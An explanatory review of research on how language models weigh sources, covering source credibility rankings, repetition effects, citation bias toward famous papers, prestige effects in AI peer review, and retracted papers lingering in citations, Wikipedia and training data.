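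The researchers first showed the tables without sources and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They then named a source for each table and measured the change:

preference for A's source = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If the probability of table A's answer rises from 50 to 60 per cent when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Many models favour a table because of its position, whether first or second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

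The overall ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Schuster and colleagues don't present this ranking as correct. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people whom institutions overlook are sometimes more credible than the official account.

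They then compared two newspapers, one with a circulation of at most 5,000 and the other with at least 25,000. All the models tended to favour the larger paper, as well as social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID. The preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding to audience size.

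This is clearer evidence that models favour popular sources than the correlation of 0.07, because the two newspapers differed only in popularity. But it can't show that models put popularity ahead of reliability, because the prompt had no information about either paper's accuracy. Without that information, preferring the larger paper is sensible if larger papers tend to be more accurate. Both dates of birth were false, so choosing one over the other wasn't a mistake.

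The models also had to choose one of the two answers without reasoning first, which can reveal leanings too slight to change the answer a user would see. In another test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the best reply to two contradictory tables with no sources. Six of the 13 models gave it a probability of 2 per cent or less, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59 per cent. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources.

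### Recognising the better source and using it

A model can fail to favour reliable sources because it misjudges their reliability, or because it judges it well but doesn't act on that judgement. To tell these causes apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.41, so they had a fair idea of which outlets were reliable. But how far they moved their answers correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46, even though they had been told to move more for reliable outlets, so both faults contribute.

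Schuster and colleagues also found a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour. They asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between tables. The stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined the same gap with whole documents in *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy). They used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of particular sources. The trustworthy sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial rants. Each document carried a web address or the label "Unknown", and they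 instructed the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources. Irrelevant web pages surrounded the documents, as they might in a real search.

There were three tasks:

- The model saw a single untrustworthy document that answered a factual question, and should have replied that it didn't know.
- The model saw a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document with slightly different figures, and should have given the trustworthy one's figure.
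- The model wrote a factual summary from a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document, and should have left out whatever only the untrustworthy one said.

The table shows the percentage of errors, averaged over the sources. GPT-4o answers directly, while the other three models reason before they answer.

| Model | Repeats a lone bad source | Fails to give the better source's figure | Uses the bad source in a summary |
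|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 9 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 4 | 42 |
| o3 | 100 | 5 | 54 |

Reasoning models were much better at choosing between two contradictory documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman think reasoning helps because the model can write down which source is unreliable and then take this into account. Model size mattered less. On this task, o3-mini beat GPT-4o despite probably being much smaller, and the larger Llama and Gemma models were not consistently better than the smaller ones.

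The advantage shrank or vanished on the other tasks. When given only one document, o3 and o4-mini nearly always repeated it, even if it was fan fiction. In summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o. Some of these errors are debatable, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, and most summaries included material from it. Without Reddit, the average error in summaries falls to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 per cent for both GPT-4o and o4-mini, but is still 48 per cent for o3. A second language model judged whether a summary had used the bad source, which adds some uncertainty.

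Models could say which sources were better when asked, but they sometimes failed even after doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, noted early in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source. Its first draft still hinted at a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction, and its final summary named it.

The writing style of these documents may have revealed their sources, since 4chan posts and encyclopaedia articles are written differently. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted contradictory versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. Error rates were generally higher. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24 per cent. But Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22 per cent of cases, so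 it rarely gave the unreliable site's version. In one of these replies, it also stated that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

### Newer models differ widely

All three experiments used models that are now well behind the best. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tested 13 models, including several more recent ones. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where something is. The prompt included each observer's record, with one correct in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how often the model's choice changed with them.

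If nothing else separates the reports, Bayes' rule favours the observer with the better record. An observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, while one who is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The first observer's answer is then about 88 per cent likely to be correct. Eight reports are a small sample, so the true figure is less certain, but that observer is still the better choice. A model that always followed this rule would reverse its choice whenever the observers' records were swapped, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

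| Model | Identifies the better observer | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify which observer had the better record. GPT-6 Sol always used this information and Qwen3.8-27B never did, so poor use of reliability is not a general property of language models. Age alone doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3.8-27B did no better than the older Qwen3.5-27B, whose choices shifted by less than one point.

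These results are less directly about fame than those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary popularity. Their prompt also stated each observer's record, whereas a search result rarely comes with one, so a model has to recall how accurate the outlet is. A model could score 100 points in their scenarios and still favour a famous outlet when it has no track record to consult.

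### A table shown twice

The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found was easy to overturn. They set the source that models favoured most, a government agency, against the one models favoured least, social media users, and gave the users' version extra support in three ways. In the first, a true majority, two different users each had their own copy of the table. In the second, the majority was merged into one table with both users named in its heading. The third showed the same user's table twice.

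The true majority moved the models' probabilities by 34 points on average and reversed the ranking in all 13 models. Plain repetition moved them almost as much, by 30 points, though no second person had said anything. The merged majority moved them by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

Comparing the three settings separates the effect of a second user from the effect of a second copy of the table. A second user added about 4 points when the table already appeared twice and 6 when it appeared once. Printing the table a second time added 28 points when there were two users and 30 when there was one. The models therefore gave more weight to the second copy, even though a second copy of one user's table has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing, while a second user might have separate knowledge. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth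 effect in people.

In a real search, repeated documents usually come from different outlets, often because the outlets reprint the same story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models almost never accepted a claim without a supporting report. The table gives the percentage of claims they accepted when reports from invented outlets supported them.

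| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so these figures measure how much evidence a model required rather than how well it detects lies. The two smaller models found three copies far more convincing than one report, even with a note saying all three were reprints of a single wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies, and its rise from 64 to 76 per cent could be due to chance. With the note attached, it rejected every claim, even though three copies of a report are still as good as one. This included the true claims, so it seems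 to have read the note as a warning about the story.

When Schuster and colleagues had Llama 3.2 choose between two tables, it favoured the one that a single user had repeated. But when Metales and colleagues had it judge claims one at a time, it accepted none of them if all three copies came from one outlet. A model's response to repetition evidently depends on the task, so neither percentage necessarily applies to a chatbot's ordinary answers.

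Ten identical reports persuaded phi4 only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for three. When Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55 per cent in phi4 and 50 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival agencies don't normally publish the same text. This is weak evidence against a preference for famous sources, because three of the four models already accepted nearly everything when the reports were worded differently, so famous names could hardly have raised acceptance further.

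Newer models seem less vulnerable to plain repetition. In further scenarios, Zhang and colleagues first repeated a report, then had a second person pass it on, and finally gave that person a separate observation. Repetition moved GPT-5.4's choices by 3 points, passing the report on moved them by 1, and the separate observation moved them by 75, which is close to ideal. The separate observation moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, but repetition moved them 23 points the other way, as if repeating a report made it suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some weight to repetition (17 points) but more to a separate observation (27 points). The scenarios explained where each report came from, which a set of news articles often doesn't.

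### Better instructions and further training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to consider its sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate an outlet before answering, the correlation between shifts in the models' answers and the outlet's actual reliability rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. A prompt asking for a Bayesian update that accounted for the source's reliability also improved source discernment, but models shifted too far in general and abandoned correct answers more often. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a similar attempt with gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. When the model assessed the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before answering, its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain of about one question if the run covered all 817 questions.

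Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources for each answer and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking of sources.

Zhang and colleagues had more success giving more specific help to two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which could identify the better observer but barely used that information. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the observers' records from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. The effect stayed below 1 point throughout in a smaller Qwen model, although the rule made that model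 more responsive to whether reports had separate origins. The method also depends on someone having the facts to restate, including each source's past accuracy.

Schuster and colleagues also tried further training, on the small model Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. The student's penalty was:

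L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if its answer to a prompt with a repeated table differs from the teacher's answer to the same prompt without the repetition.

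The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals, and tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also told it to consider the credibility of its sources. When a government table was compared with an unsourced one, repeating the unsourced table originally moved the probabilities by 46 points, but only by 10 after training, a reduction of 79 per cent. Without repetition, the student's preference for the government table fell from 30 to 22 points, so it kept about 73 per cent of that preference. When government agencies were compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33 to 7 points, and the preference for government rose from 3 to 9.

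The training worked on sources the student had not seen, which suggests the student learned something general about repeated tables. But the student also became less responsive when two different users agreed in separate tables. That is an improvement if one user copied the other, but if each had checked the date of birth independently, the student would be discarding real evidence.

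## Do models favour famous papers and authors?

A researcher who asks a chatbot for references gets a handful of papers out of the hundreds that might fit. If the model keeps choosing already famous papers, it adds to the Matthew effect, in which recognised work gains further recognition faster than other work. Such a preference is fairly easy to measure because citation counts are public, but its cause is harder to find, since famous papers may also be the ones the model recalls best or that best fit the request.

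### Filling in missing references

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers, hid which works they cited, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a paper for each citation without access to search. All 166 papers first appeared online after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists.

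About 64 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar, a research database. These papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the works the human authors had cited. The gap was similar (1,257) when the comparison covered only the citations for which GPT-4 had named a real paper. It also remained after adjusting for publication year, title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

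Only about 17 per cent of GPT-4's suggested references appeared anywhere in the original paper. The rest could still be suitable, because several papers can often support the same sentence. Most of the suggested papers that exist had citation links to the original paper's references or to each other, so GPT-4 was not just listing famous papers at random.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, extended the work to 10,000 papers from many fields, published between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had, 274,951 in all. About 43 per cent of its suggestions existed. Of these, roughly 90 per cent were among the most cited 10 per cent of papers in their field and year. More than 60 per cent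 were among the most cited 1 per cent, over twice the share among the papers' own references. In every field, the model's suggestions had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references.

Checking whether the suggested papers exist could produce such a gap by itself. A model is more likely to get a famous title exactly right, so the check may remove mainly its attempts at obscure ones. For each paper, Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of the paper's most cited real references. If 12 of 30 suggestions existed, for example, they used the 12 most cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations.

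Algaba and colleagues point out that frequency in the training text is a likely cause, because the title of a famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists. GPT-4 tended to find the right reference when the human authors had cited a famous paper, and to invent one when they had cited an obscure paper. Models have the same difficulty with other rare facts. The gap may therefore reflect what the models could remember more than what they preferred. A model that can search doesn't depend on its memory in this way.

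### Choosing when every paper is visible

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the models all the candidates to choose from. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and the field's classics. The models were given the real titles and abstracts with invented author surnames and randomly assigned years, but no citation counts or places of publication.

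Each prompt showed 30 of the 120 papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or a position piece citing at most ten of them. With 120 prompts, each paper came up about 30 times. The researchers compared each model's choices with random choices from the same 30 papers, using the same number of citations. Even random choice gives the top tenth of papers 15.6 per cent of citations, because some papers come up more often by chance.

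The eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the top tenth of papers between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of their citations. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. Under random choice, a given paper has a one in four chance of appearing in a prompt and, if it appears, about a one in three chance of being cited, or one in twelve overall. The chance that it goes uncited in all 120 prompts is (11/12)¹²⁰, about 3 in 100,000. Chance can't explain even two such papers, so each model must have consistently favoured some papers over others.

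This preference only mattered because of the limit on citations. In trial runs without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random.

The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than random choice would. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. If these shared preferences were an error, the eleven models would count as only about one and a half independent ones, by the formula for partly dependent estimates.

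Using several models is therefore a weak remedy. An equal mixture of all eleven kept 72 per cent of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists. The best mixture kept about 55 per cent, but it used only the three models that concentrated their citations least. The best single model would have kept about 60 per cent.

### What the experts chose

Eight researchers who knew the field also completed 53 of the 120 prompts. They only had to select papers, so the models repeated these prompts in a version that asked for only a list. The table compares the experts and the models on these 53 prompts.

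| | Citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, matched to the experts | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Experts, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
| Eleven models, writing a text | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eleven models, giving only a list | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |

The experts' pooled choices were indistinguishable from random ones. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most about 7.5 per cent as strong as the average model's. They conclude that the models aren't simply ranking papers by the relevance any competent reader would see in the abstracts.

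That conclusion depends on a small group of experts, one of whom completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' choices on one half of the prompts also barely predicted their choices on the other half. Careful readers who thought some of the papers were much better than others should have been more consistent, since the topic never changed. The experts may have seen the papers as roughly interchangeable, or they may have chosen quickly. Either way, their choices don't show that the models' favourites were bad papers.

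### Adding the models' own papers

The researchers then ran eleven more rounds with eight of the models, leaving out the Claude models because they kept exceeding the citation limit. After each round, they added the 120 texts a model had written to the pool as new papers. By the end the pool held 1,440 papers, 120 of them real, and each panel was still 30 papers drawn at random.

At first the models cited a real paper 33 per cent of the times it appeared. By the last round this rate averaged 63 per cent across models, with a high of 92 per cent. But the average panel now held only 2.4 real papers, so at that rate they received about 1.5 of its ten or so citations. Real papers' share of all citations therefore fell from 100 to about 16 per cent.

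A fixed preference for the real papers could cause both effects, because a real paper has fewer strong rivals when most of the panel is generated text. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues compared panels from the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. Each additional real rival lowered a real paper's chance of being cited by as much as 3 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by a negligible amount for GPT-4.1 mini.

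Citations also became more concentrated as the pool grew, but much of this would have happened even if papers had been cited at random. In the last round, the most-cited tenth of papers received 31 to 40 per cent of citations, compared with 29 per cent under random choice. The experiment leaves out the feedback that drives the Matthew effect outside the laboratory, because a citation in one round never made a paper more likely to appear in the next.

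### Reputation or a judgement of quality?

Hiding names and citation counts doesn't fully hide a paper's reputation, because a model may recognise the work. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini could correctly name who wrote six of the ten papers in their experiment. Earlier versions of the papers were in its training data, so the researchers had to disguise the titles and abstracts.

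Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 mini's ranking of papers depended on their wording. They had models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts, then gave GPT-5 mini the new versions. Four of the rewritten sets kept the meaning but almost none of the original phrases. GPT-5 mini's ranking barely changed with these sets (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the original ranking, after correction for noise).

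In another test, they moved each title and abstract to a different place in the list and gave it a different invented surname and year. About 97 per cent of the model's preference followed the title and abstract. The invented surnames and years still had a small effect, mostly from the surnames, though a random surname carries no information about a paper.

The models tended to favour papers on the core methods of knowledge distillation over papers on applications. For example, they favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and neglected a paper on 3D object detection. A count of method words minus application words correlated at 0.54 with the shared ranking. This could be sensible judgement, because the prompts asked about knowledge distillation or model compression in general, and a methods paper suits that request better than one on a narrow application. The models could also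 have learned from millions of reference lists that people cite methods papers more.

These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because none of them compares the ranking with the papers' real citation counts or with an independent measure of quality. Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open. The narrow range of citation counts would also make a link with fame harder to detect.

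The later rounds offer weak evidence that the models favour papers with a reputation. The models' citation rates had a correlation of 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the generated ones, which no model could have seen in training. If the models were responding to a general preference for a certain kind of abstract, the correlation for the generated papers should have been closer to that for the real ones. The evidence is weak because the generated papers were all reviews and position pieces, and may have differed from one another in ways that had little to do with methods and applications.

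### The same paper with different credentials

Other experiments show the model signs of fame and change only those signs. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 research questions in computer science. For each question, the models chose the best of ten candidate papers. They saw each paper's title, abstract, place of publication and citation count, as well as its authors' universities and h-indices. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

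When the researchers swapped these credentials between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, 39 per cent of the recommendations changed. Some would have changed anyway, because the models ran on their default settings, which normally add some randomness. When the researchers inflated the credentials of middling papers, 22 per cent changed. Random variation can hardly account for more than that, so the swap probably changed at least 17 per cent of recommendations.

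The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random variation should not favour one group. The most prestigious papers filled 30 per cent of the places but received 52 per cent of the recommendations. After the exchange they received 33 per cent, while the least prestigious papers' share rose from 12 to 20 per cent.

Inflated credentials had much less effect. The middling papers' share of recommendations rose only from 21 to 23 per cent, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance. When credentials were swapped, these two models changed 22 and 25 per cent of their recommendations, among the lowest rates, compared with 63 per cent for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

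Telling models to ignore prestige helped only partly. With the firmest instruction, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 44 to 31 per cent, but the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell much further, from 32 to 8 per cent. An explanation that mentions only a paper's content is therefore poor evidence that the credentials had no influence.

Jinadu and colleagues count any such change as bias, because the question asked for the most relevant paper and the content was the same. Someone choosing between two equally relevant papers could reasonably prefer the one from a more selective conference. But citation counts are a poor guide to which paper is more reliable, at least in the areas of social science where researchers have compared them with replication results.

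### Famous names in peer review

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. The models read the full text and gave a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers changed only the author's details, including whether the author was from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The table gives results for four of the models on accepted papers, as percentages of all comparisons.

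| Model | Higher rating with the highly ranked university | Higher rating with the lower-ranked university | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25 | 7 | 67 |
| QwQ 32B | 23 | 10 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 6 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 1 | 97 |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, though most ratings stayed the same. One review included the remark "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign". In at least 20 per cent of comparisons for every model, authors with 100 publications in top venues received higher ratings than authors with none, and the reverse was rare.

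The researchers also calculated a finer rating for seven of the models by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 57 per cent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28 per cent. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. But the comparison counts a difference of 0.01 points as much as a difference of a whole point, so it shows that the lean is consistent but doesn't measure its size.

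University rank had a modest effect on decisions in the highlighted case. QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4 per cent of the papers the conference had rejected when a highly ranked university was attached, and 17.5 per cent when a lower-ranked one was. Most of its disagreement with the conference was unrelated to the university.

Howell and colleagues found still smaller effects when GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten papers from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They attributed each paper to an author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. As editor, the model gave papers from the little-known universities quality scores about 1 per cent lower. As reviewer, it scored them about 0.6 per cent lower and recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, from a base of 6.7 per cent. These were high-quality published papers, so few were close to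 rejection, and prestige might matter more for borderline work.

Famous names had an effect in economics too. Howell and colleagues describe an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) on more than 1,000 economics papers. The models could tell better papers from worse ones, but they also rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist or an elite institution than when it carried no name. Human reviewers show similar favouritism. Howell and colleagues didn't ask people to review the same ten papers, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4o-mini was more biased than a human reviewer.

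### Recommending scholars

When models recommend people, it is harder to tell whether favouring fame is a mistake. In an audit cited by Jinadu and colleagues, Barolo and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to name top experts in physics favoured senior and highly cited researchers. Some of that preference is appropriate, because a request for top experts is partly a request for well-known people. The same preference would be a fault if someone asked who could best answer a particular technical question.

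The way researchers check recommendations can also make models seem to favour famous work more than they do. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined the computer science papers and scholars that models suggested, and counted any suggested article with fewer than 100 citations as false. The remaining articles therefore all have at least 100 citations, even if the model also suggested many real but obscure ones.

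Howell and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind such choices by having GPT-4.1-nano write 8,000 CVs for invented academics. The model gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and made them far more likely to have tenure, a permanent post. In the United States, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model had apparently extended a real link between prestige and publications to tenure, which tends to be less common at prestigious research universities.

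### From citing to believing

Suggesting a famous paper is not the same as repeating a false claim, since the paper may be right or may be the standard introduction to its subject. None of these experiments tested whether the favoured papers were less reliable than the others, or whether the models repeated the papers' errors. If citation counts are nearly unrelated to reliability, a preference for famous papers wouldn't make the average reference less reliable.

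Favouring highly cited papers could hide disagreement. In the muscle disease literature that Greenberg mapped, the four supportive data papers had about 50 citations each and the six critical ones about two each. If a model suggested three of these ten papers, with chances proportional to their citations, it would name only supportive papers about three quarters of the time. The reader would then have three real and relevant references, but no sign that other laboratories had looked for the protein and found almost none.

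## Do retracted papers survive in citations and in AI answers?

Evidence against a claim often appears in papers that few people cite, as it did in the muscle disease literature. A retraction should be much easier to find, because the journal publishes a notice and public databases list it. If authors and language models still repeat a retracted paper's claims without mentioning the retraction, they have missed one of the clearest warnings that a paper is unreliable.

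A retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons journals gave for about 12,700 retractions, often several for one paper. Journals cited errors or unreliable results in 27 per cent of retractions, plagiarism in 11 per cent and duplicate publication in 10 per cent. A plagiarised finding may be correct, though someone else deserves the citation. But a reader who relies on a retracted paper should at least know that it was retracted.

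### What authors write after a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. Articles cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction.

Some of these authors couldn't have known about the retraction because it came after they had finished writing. In a study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, medical journals took a median of 224 days to publish an article after submission, and the longest wait was 1,034 days. This delay can explain many citations in the first year or two after a retraction, but some retracted papers are still cited more than ten years later.

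Most retracted papers receive few citations after retraction. Half of those that Hsiao and Schneider examined had no more than two citations after the year of retraction, and three quarters had no more than six, though one had 844. In Gracia's random sample from all fields, 212 of 397 retracted papers (53 per cent) had at least one citation that came a year or more after retraction. The median was one. A single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, so the average of 5.6 is a poor guide to the typical paper.

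Authors who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction if it made the news. The best-known example is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which the journal partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. A study summarised by Hsiao and Schneider found that 38 per cent of citations to the paper from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged the retraction, compared with 72 per cent from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 48 per cent. In studies of ordinary retractions, it was usually below 7 per cent.

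A retracted result can also spread through articles that don't cite the retracted paper. One case study followed 35 articles that had reported a retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Of the 161 other articles that cited those 35, 23 relied on the retracted paper's information without citing it. Checking the reference lists of those 23 articles against a database of retractions would not have turned up the retracted paper.

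### Does retraction reduce citations?

There is good evidence that retraction reduces citations. Hsiao and Schneider cite a comparison of 250 retracted papers over equal periods before and after retraction, in which citations fell for 240 of them. But citations to most papers eventually fall anyway. Kühberger and colleagues (2022) and Shuai and colleagues (2017) accounted for this by comparing retracted papers with similar papers that journals had not retracted, and both found that retraction reduced citations. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) take this result as a sign that the literature partly corrects itself.

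A 2026 study by Hugo Studd and colleagues found that retractions and other journal notices had almost no effect on citation rates. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher whose work they had reported to the journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41, leaving 70 with no notice. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at a similar rate whether or not a paper had a notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*.

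The notices came out an average of five years after publication, about when citations were peaking. Simply comparing citations before and after the notice would therefore have made a decline that was about to happen anyway look like an effect of the notice. Studd and colleagues told Retraction Watch that by the time the notices came out, the trials were probably part of the literature and the databases that other researchers draw on.

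This does not show that retractions never work. Only 23 of the 172 papers had been retracted, and the comparison papers were by the same author and had attracted the same complaints. If the allegations put some researchers off all his work, citations would have fallen in both groups and the comparison would not have shown the drop. Studd and colleagues think their result applies more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, but Jodi Schneider, who has studied retractions for years, is less convinced.

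Poor indexing also weakens a notice, because most researchers find papers through an index or a reference manager and rarely go back to the journal's page. Studd and colleagues say that two publishers put editors' notes about the trials on the articles' web pages, but the indexes didn't pick them up. A reader commenting on the same report had exported the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science, a large citation index. The words "Retracted Article" appeared only in the article-type field, and the reference manager EndNote raised no alert. A PDF saved before the retraction carries no warning either.

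### Wikipedia

Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article within minutes of a retraction. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5 per cent of them before the retraction, 20.1 per cent afterwards without a warning, and 28.4 per cent with the retraction noted in the text.

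Wikipedia editors who cited a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction 59 per cent of the time (28.4 out of 48.5), about eleven times the rate in biomedical articles. Some of this difference probably comes from Wikipedia's subject matter, since an article about a scientific scandal will cite the retracted paper because of its retraction.

The median time to correct the other citations, by removing them or adding a warning to the text, was 3.68 years. A tag in the list of references didn't count as a correction, so some readers may have had a warning earlier. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

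Wikipedia citations of retracted papers tended to be corrected sooner when the paper had more mentions on Twitter before the retraction, but later when it had more academic citations. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Corrections also came sooner when RetractionBot, a program that compares Wikipedia's references with a database of retractions, had flagged the citation.

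Retracted papers make up less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. Shi told Retraction Watch that this mostly reflects how rare retractions are, and isn't evidence that editors avoid bad science. The Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers had more than 250 million page views by October 2024, though most visitors probably never reached the sentence with the citation.

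### When a model doesn't know about the retraction

A language model may repeat a retracted finding because it didn't learn about the retraction in training, because it didn't search for the notice when it could have, or because it found the notice but failed to use it. These failures look the same to the user but need different fixes.

Text used to train language models often includes a retracted paper without its retraction notice. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for this training, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 12,200 were there, and the collection contained no mention of the retraction for 79 per cent of those. Gracia relied on an AI model for nearly all the reading, and he co-founded a company that sells related tools, but he published the readings so that others can check them. Commercial models also train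 on web pages, which may mention the retractions.

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether such news had any effect. They chose 217 papers that had received a great deal of online attention. Most had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or disputed. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores.

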